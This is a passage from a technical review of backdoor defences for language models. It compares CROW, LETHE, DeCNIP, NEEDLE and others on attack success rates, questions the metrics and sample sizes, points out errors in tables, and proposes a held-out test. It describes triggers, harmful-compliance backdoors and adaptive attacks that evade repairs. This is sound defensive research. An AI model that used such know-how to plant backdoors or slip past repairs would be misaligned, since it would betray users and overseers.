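| Min, Pham and Sun | Gemma-2-9B | Insults and refusals | Not given | 99.9% → 99.9% | 3.4% incoherent afterwards |

In the CROW paper, 26 of the 30 main tests ended with an ASR below 5%. None of these averages is close to that. Some of the small reductions may also be due to chance. Iwahana and colleagues measured each ASR on 99 prompts, and Huo and colleagues' percentages imply the same number. With 99 prompts, chance alone typically moves an ASR near 75% by about four points.

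The original CROW experiments covered insults, refusals and code injection on Llama-2, Mistral-7B and CodeLlama. The papers in the table use newer models, a different target behaviour or both, so they show how far CROW generalises but not whether another group would reproduce the original figures.

### Whether everyone ran the same defence

Huo and colleagues stayed closest to CROW's original settings, with $\alpha=5.5$, $\epsilon=0.1$ and 100 clean examples. Iwahana and colleagues used the version of CROW in the BackdoorLLM benchmark's code, with $\alpha=10$. On Llama-3.1-8B, CROW lowered the average ASR of harmful-compliance backdoors by 2.0 points with $\alpha=5.5$ and by 3.7 points with $\alpha=10$. The two tests also used different backdoors, so the comparison is loose, but it gives little reason to think that CROW failed only because $\alpha$ was too small.

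Li, Han and colleagues ran CROW's public code at its default settings. They don't give the value of $\alpha$, though Kim and colleagues found 5.5 in the released code. (The $\alpha$ in the pruning paper's own tables is a setting of the pruning method.)

The tests by Min, Pham and Sun are the hardest to interpret, even though all three helped develop CROW. They trained for one pass over the 100 examples on Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, but for five passes on Qwen2.5-7B. If they used the same batches of eight as for plain fine-tuning, one pass came to only about 12 weight updates, compared with about 60 in the original recipe. They chose the one-pass result for Gemma because a second pass often made the model collapse. Yet in the tests by Li, Han and colleagues, CROW lowered the same model's MT-Bench score by only 0.27 points, so the two groups probably did not run the same procedure.

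Min, Pham and Sun also describe CROW's loss differently, as a penalty on moving away from the original model. Such a penalty should remove few backdoors and do little damage to the model. This fits the results on Gemma and, less well, those on Qwen. It doesn't fit the results on Llama-3-8B, where CROW removed most of the backdoors and made almost a quarter of the answers to ordinary prompts incoherent. The description may not match the code, or some other setting may have mattered more.

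The incoherence figures also need some care, because an automatic check counts an answer as incoherent if it is very repetitive, consists mostly of symbols or has fewer than ten characters. A correct answer of one short word would therefore count as incoherent.

### Why harmful compliance survives

Li, Han and colleagues provide the broadest comparison of defences on this target behaviour. They backdoored five models with four attacks and tested each on 712 harmful requests. They counted an attack as successful only if one classifier labelled the answer unsafe and another labelled it as following the request.

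Their own method, DeCNIP, searches for a three-token string that makes the model respond to harmful requests as it does to ordinary ones. It then finds the roughly 0.1% of neurons whose activity changes most when the string is present and shrinks their weights.

The table averages their results over the five models. The Alpaca score is a language model's rating of answers to everyday instructions.

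| Defence | ASR | MT-Bench | Alpaca score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.18% | 7.62 | 69.5% |
| Quantization | 52.27% | 7.43 | 68.6% |
| CROW | 44.60% | 7.45 | 63.1% |
| CleanGen | 37.91% | 7.40 | 67.9% |
| Pruning | 29.86% | 5.96 | 56.9% |
| Safety fine-tuning | 22.61% | 6.67 | 56.5% |
| DeCNIP | 2.52% | 7.20 | 69.3% |

CROW has the best MT-Bench score of any defence in the table, but it left more of the backdoors working than every other defence except quantization. It lowered the Alpaca score by more than six points on average, and by 12 on Qwen3-8B, but hardly changed the MT-Bench score. DeCNIP had a far lower attack success rate (ASR) than CROW, although its developers adjusted its thresholds for each model and left CROW at its default settings.

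Safety fine-tuning has a low ASR partly because it badly damaged one of the models. Qwen2.5-7B solved 74.76% of the HumanEval programming problems before this training and 0.43% afterwards, and a model that can barely write a program is unlikely to carry out many harmful requests.

The training data seems to matter more than the consistency loss. When Huo and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored Llama-3-8B on 300 maths problems, the average attack success rate rose slightly, from 76.77% to 78.38%. When Iwahana and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on harmful requests paired with refusals, the rate fell from 84.85% to 56.57%. CROW's usual clean examples are ordinary instructions, which don't train the model to refuse.

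The methods that worked best here all used harmful requests, 50 for DeCNIP and 200 for the dummy backdoor. BEEAR also relies on knowing the target behaviour. On a grammatical trigger, it lowered the ASR from 77.78% to 16.16%, while the ASR after CROW was 76.77%. CROW is therefore being compared with defences that start with information about the kind of behaviour to look for. The comparison is still useful to a defender worried specifically about harmful compliance, but it isn't a fair test of how well CROW uses the information it gets.

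A fairer test would be to run CROW and plain fine-tuning on the same 100 examples, half of them refusals of harmful requests. If CROW then did much better than fine-tuning, the consistency loss would be helping and the problem would be the usual examples. If they did equally well, the loss would add little for this target behaviour.

Li, Han and colleagues' study of hidden states in Llama-2-7B may also help explain CROW's poor results. They compared ordinary requests, harmful requests, and harmful requests containing the trigger. In the first layer, the two kinds of harmful request had similar hidden states. By layers 11 and 21, the triggered requests had begun to shift towards the ordinary ones, and in layer 31 they were closer to the ordinary requests than to the untriggered harmful ones.

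On this interpretation, the trigger makes the model treat a harmful request as a normal one. The model then processes the request in its usual helpful way, so a penalty on irregular processing would probably do little to suppress the response. Part of the similarity in layer 31 may only reflect that the model is about to comply in both cases. That explanation is less plausible for the shift in the middle layers.

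CROW's partial success against nanoGCG's attack text, on a model without a backdoor, does not necessarily contradict this. Such text is usually gibberish, and Min, Pham and Sun found that it disturbs the first few layers most. CROW may have smoothed out that disturbance, which a trigger such as "Current year: 2024" might not cause.

Huo and colleagues looked at how a model separates harmful requests from harmless ones. For each layer, they took the average hidden state over harmful prompts minus the average over harmless prompts:

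$$r_l = \frac{1}{|P_h|}\sum_{x\in P_h} h_l(x)\;-\;\frac{1}{|P_c|}\sum_{x\in P_c} h_l(x)$$

Here $P_h$ and $P_c$ are the two sets of prompts. The researchers then computed the cosine similarity between this direction in the trusted base model and in the fine-tuned one. The direction had drifted further from the base model's in five backdoored versions of Llama-3.1-8B than in a version trained only on clean maths data. None of these measurements used a trigger.

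CROW's loss doesn't detect a change of this sort, because it only compares a token's hidden state with the same token's state one layer earlier. Those states can change smoothly from layer to layer even when the model has lost some of the distinction between harmful and harmless prompts. However, the clean version was never trained on harmful answers, with or without a trigger, so the drift might come from such training in general rather than from the backdoor. Testing a version trained on harmful answers without any trigger would help separate the two explanations.

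LoRA-Patch uses these directions to repair the model while it runs, adding a fixed vector, mostly along the base model's direction, to the hidden states in the last eight layers. On Llama-3-8B, this lowered the average ASR to 38.97%, about half the original. The repair was less effective when the attacker trained the backdoored model to keep the base model's directions. With the BadMagic trigger, 60.61% of these attacks still succeeded after the repair, compared with 21.21% for the ordinary attack.

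### Insults and refusals on newer models

Min, Pham and Sun tested the same target behaviours as the original CROW paper, so their results are more informative about the effect of changing the model. Splitting their averages by target behaviour gives the following ASRs.

| Model | Insults, fine-tuning | Insults, CROW | Refusals, fine-tuning | Refusals, CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 32.7% | 23.5% | 7.9% | 10.0% |
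| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.9% | 50.1% | 99.5% | 98.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 100% | 99.6% | 99.8% |

(The insult average for Llama-3-8B leaves out one model that insulted users even without a trigger.)

CROW clearly beat fine-tuning only on insults, and only on two of the three models. Its lead was larger on Qwen, where CROW trained for five passes and fine-tuning for two, so part of the lead could come from the extra training. On refusals, CROW was at best one point ahead, also on Qwen. In the original tests, its best result against fine-tuning was on a refusal backdoor in Llama-2-7B, but it had no similar success here.

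Min, Pham and Sun propose that the failures on Qwen occur because LoRA stores the backdoor in "orthogonal low-rank subspaces", which roughly means directions in the weights that the later training doesn't change. That could be true, but it doesn't explain why the models differ. All three received their backdoors through the same kind of LoRA training, and both repairs removed most of the backdoors on Llama-3-8B.

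Model family doesn't explain the differences either. CROW achieved nothing on Gemma-2-9B in these tests, but in the tests by Li, Han and colleagues, the same model had the largest relative reduction of the five, from 30.01% to 17.60%. The strength of the backdoor may matter more, since Gemma started at 30% in their tests and almost 100% in these. The toy example of merging would suggest this, because a trigger that only just outweighs the ordinary evidence is easier to defeat.

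But a backdoor's ASR before repair is a poor guide to its strength. On Llama-3-8B, CROW removed most of the insult and refusal backdoors, which began at an ASR of 97.5%, and hardly affected the harmful-compliance backdoors, which began at 76.77%. If a trigger always produces the attacker's answer, the ASR is 100% whether that answer was slightly or far more probable than the normal one. Researchers could measure this difference in probability directly and check whether it predicts which backdoors survive.

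### The trigger and the way it got in

The results show no consistent order in how hard different kinds of trigger are for CROW. On Qwen2.5-7B, CROW reduced the ASR of the insult backdoor with a grammatical trigger to 2.0%, but the backdoor triggered by a writing style kept an ASR of 88.8%. On Llama-3-8B, the ASR of the writing-style backdoor fell to 2.1%. The backdoor triggered by the single word "BadMagic" kept an ASR of 88.5% on Qwen and 41.5% on Llama-3-8B, although such an odd string might be expected to disturb the layers and so be the easiest target.

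Li, Han and colleagues argue that existing defences fail on backdoors made by editing weights directly, because their designers had fine-tuned backdoors in mind. Their results for CROW don't support this. Averaged over the five models, these are the ASRs for each attack:

| Attack | How it enters the model | Before | After CROW | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEdit | Weight editing | 68.9% | 45.3% | 34% |
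| JailbreakEdit | Weight editing | 43.5% | 28.2% | 35% |
| VPI | Fine-tuning | 73.4% | 50.6% | 31% |
| Sleeper | Fine-tuning | 74.9% | 54.4% | 27% |

If anything, CROW did slightly better on the edited models. It is not certain that the BadEdit models were edited, because the paper's tables of coding and Alpaca scores label the same models "Badnet", the name of a data-poisoning attack. JailbreakEdit is clearly an editing attack, but CROW's average against it combines very different results. CROW reduced the ASR from 74.17% to 27.64% on Llama-2-7B and from 69.31% to 59.58% on Llama-3.1-8B. On Gemma-2-9B, the ASR rose from 21.39% to 25.69%.

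In these results, the best predictor of how well a defence works is the backdoor's target behaviour, with harmful compliance the hardest to remove, though this depends on comparing different groups' experiments. The model, the trigger and the implanting method matter in some cases, but not in a pattern that a defender could use. This unevenness is roughly what one would expect if backdoors share only some of their internal mechanisms, since a defence that disrupts a part used by one backdoor could easily miss another. Mahmoud and colleagues saw the same unevenness when they suppressed single features inside a model, which nearly eliminated some backdoors and barely affected others.

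### Biased opinions

Das and colleagues test CROW against a stronger attacker than the other papers do: the company or person who builds the model and wants it to spread a slanted view of some topic. This attacker can poison as much of the training set as they like, instead of having to hide a few poisoned examples in someone else's data. The study includes more than 1,000 evaluations, with both fixed strings and topics as triggers.

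Both kinds of trigger could make a model more negative about the chosen topic, and topic triggers generally worked better. Neither was good at making it more positive. Das and colleagues found that CROW and CleanGen could both weaken the backdoors, but each either made the model substantially less useful (measured with MMLU) or required substantially more computation. CROW presumably caused the drop in usefulness, because CleanGen runs a second model with every query, which would explain the extra computation.

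They chose CROW to stand for all defences that work on the suspect model alone. They argue that hidden states depend on the weights and embeddings and determine the output, so a defence based on hidden states "subsumes" defences based on the others. This doesn't follow, because two defences can use the same hidden states and change the model in quite different ways. BEEAR also works on hidden states, and in tests by Iwahana and colleagues it reduced a random-string backdoor's success rate to 8.08%, where CROW left it at 75.76%, though BEEAR badly damaged the model. The results for biased opinions are evidence about CROW and CleanGen, and other defences could do better or worse.

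### What these papers leave untested

None of the five papers tests LETHE or the earlier 2024 defence, so they provide no outside check on the merging results that Chen and colleagues report. The closest they come is a remark by Li, Han and colleagues that the developers of PEFTGuard, a backdoor detector for LoRA-trained models, found "fine-mixing" to be an effective repair. Fine-mixing is similar to merging because it combines the backdoored weights with those of the original pretrained model, but LETHE first trains a clean model on the task.

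The experiments in *LoRA-Patch* would make a good test of merging. The defender has a trusted base model and 300 clean maths problems, and the attacker has taught a backdoored model to comply with harmful requests. The defender could train the base model on the maths problems and merge the result with the backdoored model. The base model already refuses harmful requests, so both models should be able to refuse them. Going by the toy example, merging should then weaken the trigger without weakening the refusals. CROW failed in this setting, so a success for merging would be informative.

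Locphylax and MB-Defense don't appear in these comparisons either, and of the five groups, only the one that invented the dummy backdoor tested it. The evidence for planted backdoors may be strong in the inventors' own tests, but nobody in these papers has tried the methods on attacks that the inventors didn't choose.

Another gap is the size of the models tested. CROW's own tests stop at 13 billion parameters, and the later averages come from models with 7 to 9 billion. Min, Pham and Sun also backdoored the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, but they tested only their monitor on it and left CROW for future work. Li, Han and colleagues went up to Llama-2-70B with DeCNIP, which reduced the average ASR from 56.53% to 7.33%, but they didn't run CROW for comparison. In the *Sleeper Agents* experiments, larger models were more likely to keep their backdoors, so results from small models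 may not carry over.

The four papers in the first table also implant their backdoors late, by fine-tuning or editing a finished model. A backdoor learned in pretraining goes through much more training afterwards, and may have become part of circuits the model uses for ordinary tasks. The Gaperon models would allow a direct test, because their developers planted harmless triggers during pretraining. Researchers could run CROW on one and check whether the Latin trigger still switches the language and whether the model still writes good French and German.

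Finally, these tests use single prompts, whereas an agent reads web pages, files and the output of other programs, any of which could contain a trigger, and it may act on the result several steps later. The choice of clean examples could also become a problem. Min, Pham and Sun found that their monitor needs clean examples from the setting where the model will work, because calibrating it on general instructions didn't carry over to an email assistant or to questions about code. CROW might have the same weakness if its 100 examples are short instructions and the trigger appears in the middle of a long document.

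## What the success measures count and miss

Nearly every result so far is an attack success rate (ASR). A model that stops insulting the user but refuses, rambles or gets the answer wrong has an ASR of zero, even though it hasn't recovered. Clean accuracy and MT-Bench scores don't show this failure either, because their prompts contain no trigger.

### When the attack stops but the answers stay bad

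A 2026 replication of *Backdoor Attribution* shows how large the difference can be. It tested two repairs that need triggered prompts and are not among the defences discussed here. The backdoor made Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-2-7B reply "I am sorry. I can not help with that" to prompts containing "Current Year: 2024". One repair switches off the attention heads most involved in the backdoor. The other sums those heads' average outputs on triggered prompts into a "backdoor vector" and subtracts it from the hidden states at one layer.

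The original ASR counted only the exact refusal sentence. The replication instead used a language model to label each answer as good, strange, wrong or refused, and then calculated

$$\text{behavioural ASR} = 1-\frac{\text{share of good answers to triggered prompts}}{\text{share of good answers expected without the trigger}}$$

After the vector repair, Qwen gave good answers to 20.70% of triggered prompts, compared with an expected 73.83%, so its behavioural attack success rate (ASR) was 72%. The repair lowered behavioural ASR by only 28 points, while ordinary ASR fell by 75. On Llama-2, behavioural ASR fell by 46 points and ordinary ASR by 95. Switching off heads in Llama-2 seemed to stop about 30% of attacks but actually stopped about 1%, because many answers had changed only to variations on "We are sorry".

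The choice of measure also affected which layer looked best. Subtracting the vector at layer 20 of Llama-2 gave the lowest ASR, but 69.5% of the answers were "Sorry. I can not help with that". Layer 11 produced about ten times as many good answers. The 46-point reduction comes from the layer with the most good answers, and choosing the layer by ASR would have produced far fewer of them.

These numbers don't apply to CROW, LETHE or the planted-backdoor defences, which change the model differently. Some tests of planted backdoors did measure recovery. Iwahana and colleagues checked whether correct maths answers returned, and Kim and Lee scored the answers to instructions that contained the trigger.

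Kim and colleagues measured more than ASR when they compared CROW with NEEDLE, their own method for known triggers. The table shows averages over six backdoors in Gemma-3-4B. Capability is the relative change across general benchmarks, and the last column is the change in the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer.

| Defence | Trigger known? | ASR | Capability | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
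| Clean fine-tuning | No | 69.25% | +0.77% | +1.44 points |
| CROW | No | 5.00% | −14.80% | +19.78 points |
| Fine-tuning with the trigger inserted | Yes | 29.42% | +0.70% | +5.96 points |
| NEEDLE | Yes | 1.67% | −0.48% | +3.95 points |

CROW comes a close second on attack success rate (ASR), and it doesn't require knowing the trigger. But the other columns show that it made the model much less useful and more willing to help with harmful requests. On Qwen3-4B, CROW did less damage to the model but left an average ASR of 63.25%.

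### How testers decide that an attack succeeded

Kim and colleagues identify insults and refusals using the keyword lists from the BackdoorLLM benchmark. An answer counts as a refusal if it contains any of eight phrases, including "sorry", "as an AI" and "will not". It counts as an insult if it contains any phrase on the insult list, which includes "stupid" and "negative".

This rule catches "We are sorry", which an exact match would miss, but it misses "I can't help with that" and counts a correct answer about negative numbers as an insult. An ASR of one or two per cent may therefore include no real attacks.

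Comparing the attack success rate (ASR) with the rate on untriggered prompts helps to show how much difference the trigger makes. After NEEDLE removed the BadMagic insult from Gemma, Kim and colleagues found both rates were 3%, so the trigger no longer made a measurable difference.

The judge in the *Lethe* chat tests checks only for harm and, according to Chen and colleagues' formula, is given only the answer, not the prompt. A refusal, a rambling answer and a good answer can all pass. AutoPoison can make a model promote a brand, and an answer that does so could easily pass too.

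Classification has a milder version of the same problem. If a repaired model labels a sad tweet "anger" instead of the attacker's "joy", the attack has failed but the answer is still wrong.

### One score for two measures

The harmonic mean that Chen and colleagues used to compare merging methods is their defence score (DS), in which CDA stands for clean accuracy:

$$\text{DS} = \frac{2\,(1-\text{ASR})\times\text{CDA}}{(1-\text{ASR})+\text{CDA}}\times 100$$

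For CBA on Llama-2 with the Emotion data, LETHE left an ASR of 0.031 and a clean accuracy of 0.930:

$$\text{DS} = \frac{2\times0.969\times0.930}{0.969+0.930}\times100 \approx 94.9$$

A harmonic mean sensibly penalises a defence that does very badly on either measure, but it treats the two measures as interchangeable. An ASR of 3.1% with a clean accuracy of 93.0% gives 94.9. An ASR of 7.0% with a clean accuracy of 96.9% gives the same score, although more than twice as many attacks succeed. A model that is perfect on clean prompts but gives the attacker's answer to almost one triggered prompt in ten also scores 94.9.

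The defence score also depends heavily on how hard the ordinary task is. The original Llama solved only 7.3% of the HumanEval programming problems, and the code-injection attack on it succeeded 43% of the time. LETHE stopped the attack completely and left accuracy at 7.3%, but the score rose only from 12.9 to 13.6 because low accuracy keeps the harmonic mean low.

The score is more informative when compared with its value before the repair. For AutoPoison on DeepSeek-R1, the backdoored model already scored 94.0 because the attack rarely worked. LETHE lowered the score to 88.3, so the defence made this model worse by its designers' own measure.

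### How much a few hundred prompts can show

Even a perfect result on a small test leaves some doubt. If the true ASR is $p$, the chance of seeing no successes in $n$ independent prompts is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Kim and colleagues test each attack on 200 prompts. Zero successes in 200 prompts are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 1.5%. For the 99 prompts in the dummy-backdoor tests, the limit is about 3%. A rate of 1.5% would still be useful to an attacker who can keep trying, since 50 independent attempts would give a 53% chance of at least one success. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 prompts with no successes.

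Sampling error also matters in close comparisons. Against DTBA on GPT2-XL, the ASR was 9.5% with LETHE and 13.0% with BEEAR. With 200 prompts, these would be 19 and 26 successful attacks, with 95% intervals of about 6% to 14% and 9% to 18%, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Chen and colleagues state that they used 100 chat test samples and a yes-or-no judge, which should give whole percentages. But rates such as 9.5% suggest 200 judgements. These may have come from two answers to each of 100 prompts, which would make the results less certain than if there were 200 different prompts.

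The CROW results raise a similar question about how many answers were counted. On HumanEval's 164 problems, one success would be 0.61% and two would be 1.22%, but Min and colleagues report 0.87% for CodeLlama-7B. The smallest test that gives this figure has 115 problems and one success. The 19.63% for the BadMagic refusal backdoor can't come from exactly 200 prompts either, because it isn't a multiple of 0.5%. One possible reason is that they left some answers out of the count. This might hardly change the ASR, but if the omitted answers were empty or garbled, leaving them out would hide the cases in which the attack stopped but the model failed to recover.

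The classification tests are larger. Emotion has 2,000 test tweets, so the choice of tweets adds less than one point of uncertainty either way to LETHE's 3.1%. Retraining the clean model with a different random seed could change the result by more than that, and a larger test set would not reveal this variation.

### Weak attacks and narrow benchmarks

A low ASR after a repair means little if the attack barely worked before it. On Llama-2-7B, the Sleeper insult backdoor succeeded on only 5.08% of triggered prompts without any defence. Six of the 15 insult backdoors that Min and colleagues tested started below 20%. CROW reduced all six to zero, but plain fine-tuning also brought five of them below 5%. CROW still got the ASR below 5% in 20 of the other 24 main tests, so weak attacks explain only a small part of its success.

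In the same tests, Min and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini score the quality of only the first answer in each MT-Bench conversation, because most of their backdoored models had learned from single instructions. The scores therefore don't show whether a repaired model handles follow-up questions. Scores from different papers are also hard to compare. The Llama-2-7B refusal models averaged 4.39 before repair, while Li, Han and colleagues reported 6.38 for backdoored versions of the same model. The backdoors differed, and the judge and the number of answers scored may have differed too.

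Researchers also made all these triggers and responses, and small choices in the training data can affect the results. Kim and colleagues found that BackdoorLLM's refusal data often made models give the attacker's refusal even without the trigger, especially to harmful requests. They added ordinary answers and safe refusals to make the backdoor more selective.

They also built a backdoor that inserts a secret key only when the prompt contains the trigger and asks for code. On Qwen3-4B with the BadMagic trigger, none of the four comparison defences, including CROW, lowered the ASR below 74%, even though one of them trained on prompts containing the trigger. On Gemma, the best of the four lowered it to 2.5%. CROW's success against simpler code injection on CodeLlama is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work against a more selective backdoor on another model.

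Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their synthetic attacks don't cover unwanted behaviour that arises naturally, or attacks designed to evade this kind of repair. Most tests discussed here don't cover these either.

### Where the text and the tables disagree

Several figures in the two papers by Chen and colleagues conflict. The text of the 2024 paper gives an ASR of 15.34% after their defence for CBA on GPT2-XL with SST-2, but both tables that report this result give 1.26%. For merging alone on Emotion, with the same attack and model, the text gives 16.46% and the table 4.65%. The text may contain results from an earlier run. Both SST-2 figures are lower than the 28.56% of the best competing defence, so the ranking doesn't change, but the ASR in the text is about twelve times the one in the tables.

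Another error concerns the adaptive attack that subtracts a clean model. In *Lethe*, Chen and colleagues write that their defence lowered the ASR from 99.70% to 8.59%, but the table beside this sentence shows 15.3% for Llama-2. The 8.59% is the 2024 paper's result for the original Llama. The starting figure is also wrong, because 99.70% was the ordinary attack's ASR on that model, while the adaptive attack started at 70.70%. The defence therefore lowered the adaptive attack's ASR by 62 points, rather than the 91 implied by the figures in *Lethe*.

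One *Lethe* table gives an ASR of 0.003 for DTBA where another gives 0.030. The second figure is probably right, because a test with 100 or 200 yes-or-no judgements cannot produce a rate of 0.3%. The first table also labels these results GPT2-XL, although they match the 2024 figures for GPT-J.

Two other discrepancies affect how to interpret LETHE's result against DTBA on Llama-2. Chen and colleagues describe its attack success rate (ASR) of 8.0% as better than the previous best defence, but their table shows 3.5% for fine-pruning, with nearly the same clean accuracy. In the comparison of merging methods, LETHE's default method has an ASR of 17.0% on the same attack and model, more than twice the main result.

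The most serious problem affects all the chat tests. In 2024, Chen and colleagues measured success by how closely the output matched what the attacker intended, as judged by GPT-3.5. The *Lethe* paper uses GPT-4o to judge harmfulness instead. Yet all 60 chat ASRs for GPT2-XL and Llama-2 are identical in the two papers' main tables, including those for the complete defence, which changed between the papers. If the *Lethe* paper reused the old measurements, these figures describe the earlier defence, and LETHE's own chat results on these models are unknown.

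The finding that merging greatly reduces the attack success rate in the paper's tests still holds, because the pattern appears across many models and attacks. But readers shouldn't rely on differences of a few points, or on a figure quoted in the text without checking it against the tables.

### A test that a defender could run

A defender can't measure recovery from an unknown backdoor, but can test a repair method by planting several backdoors with known triggers in separate copies of a similar model. The defender would use some of these backdoors to choose the method's settings and the rest to test it. The test backdoors should include different kinds of trigger and target behaviour, because results for one kind often don't carry over to another.

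The defender should then finalise the settings, the clean examples and the scoring rules before testing the held-out backdoors. Published results don't always meet this standard. Min and colleagues mention that raising $\alpha$ by 1 lowered the ASR of the BadMagic refusal backdoor from 19.63% to below 3%, but they could tell the increase was needed only because they knew the trigger. Chen and colleagues suggest choosing a merging method from experimental results, which requires backdoors with known triggers.

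For each held-out backdoor, the defender would write every test prompt in two versions, with and without the trigger. The backdoored model's answer to the untriggered version is the reference. A judge who doesn't know which model wrote which answer then checks whether the repaired model's answers to both versions have acceptable content. The main result would be the recovery rate:

$$R = \frac{\text{reference answers acceptable and repaired answers to the triggered version acceptable}}{\text{reference answers acceptable}}$$

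Suppose the backdoored model answers 160 of 200 untriggered prompts acceptably. When the trigger is added to those 160 prompts, the repaired model answers 120 acceptably. The recovery rate is 75%, even if the ASR is zero. Empty and garbled answers must count as failures. The defender should report the same rate separately for untriggered prompts.

Some triggers change the question. For example, "Current year: 2024" can change the correct answer to a question about someone's age. Adding a similar phrase that isn't a trigger, such as "Current year: 2019", would show how much the answers change for reasons other than the backdoor.

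A second measure needs no judge. Kim and colleagues use KL divergence to measure how much a repair changes next-token probabilities on untriggered prompts. Giving the repaired model the triggered version instead would measure recovery:

$$\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{i=1}^{|y|} D_{\text{KL}}\Big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<i})\;\Big\|\;p_{\theta'}(\cdot\mid \tau(x),y_{<i})\Big)$$

Here $y$ is the backdoored model's answer to the untriggered prompt $x$, $\tau(x)$ is the prompt with the trigger, and $\theta'$ is the repaired model. A value of zero would mean the repaired model assigns the same probabilities as if the trigger were absent. The measure also penalises harmless changes in wording, so it should supplement the comparison of content.

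The number of held-out backdoors matters as much as the number of prompts. If a repair works on all five held-out backdoors, it could still fail on up to 45% of similar ones, by the earlier formula with $n=5$. With 20 successes out of 20, the limit is 14%. Both limits assume that the test backdoors are a random sample of those that attackers use, but an attacker who knows about the test can choose a different kind.
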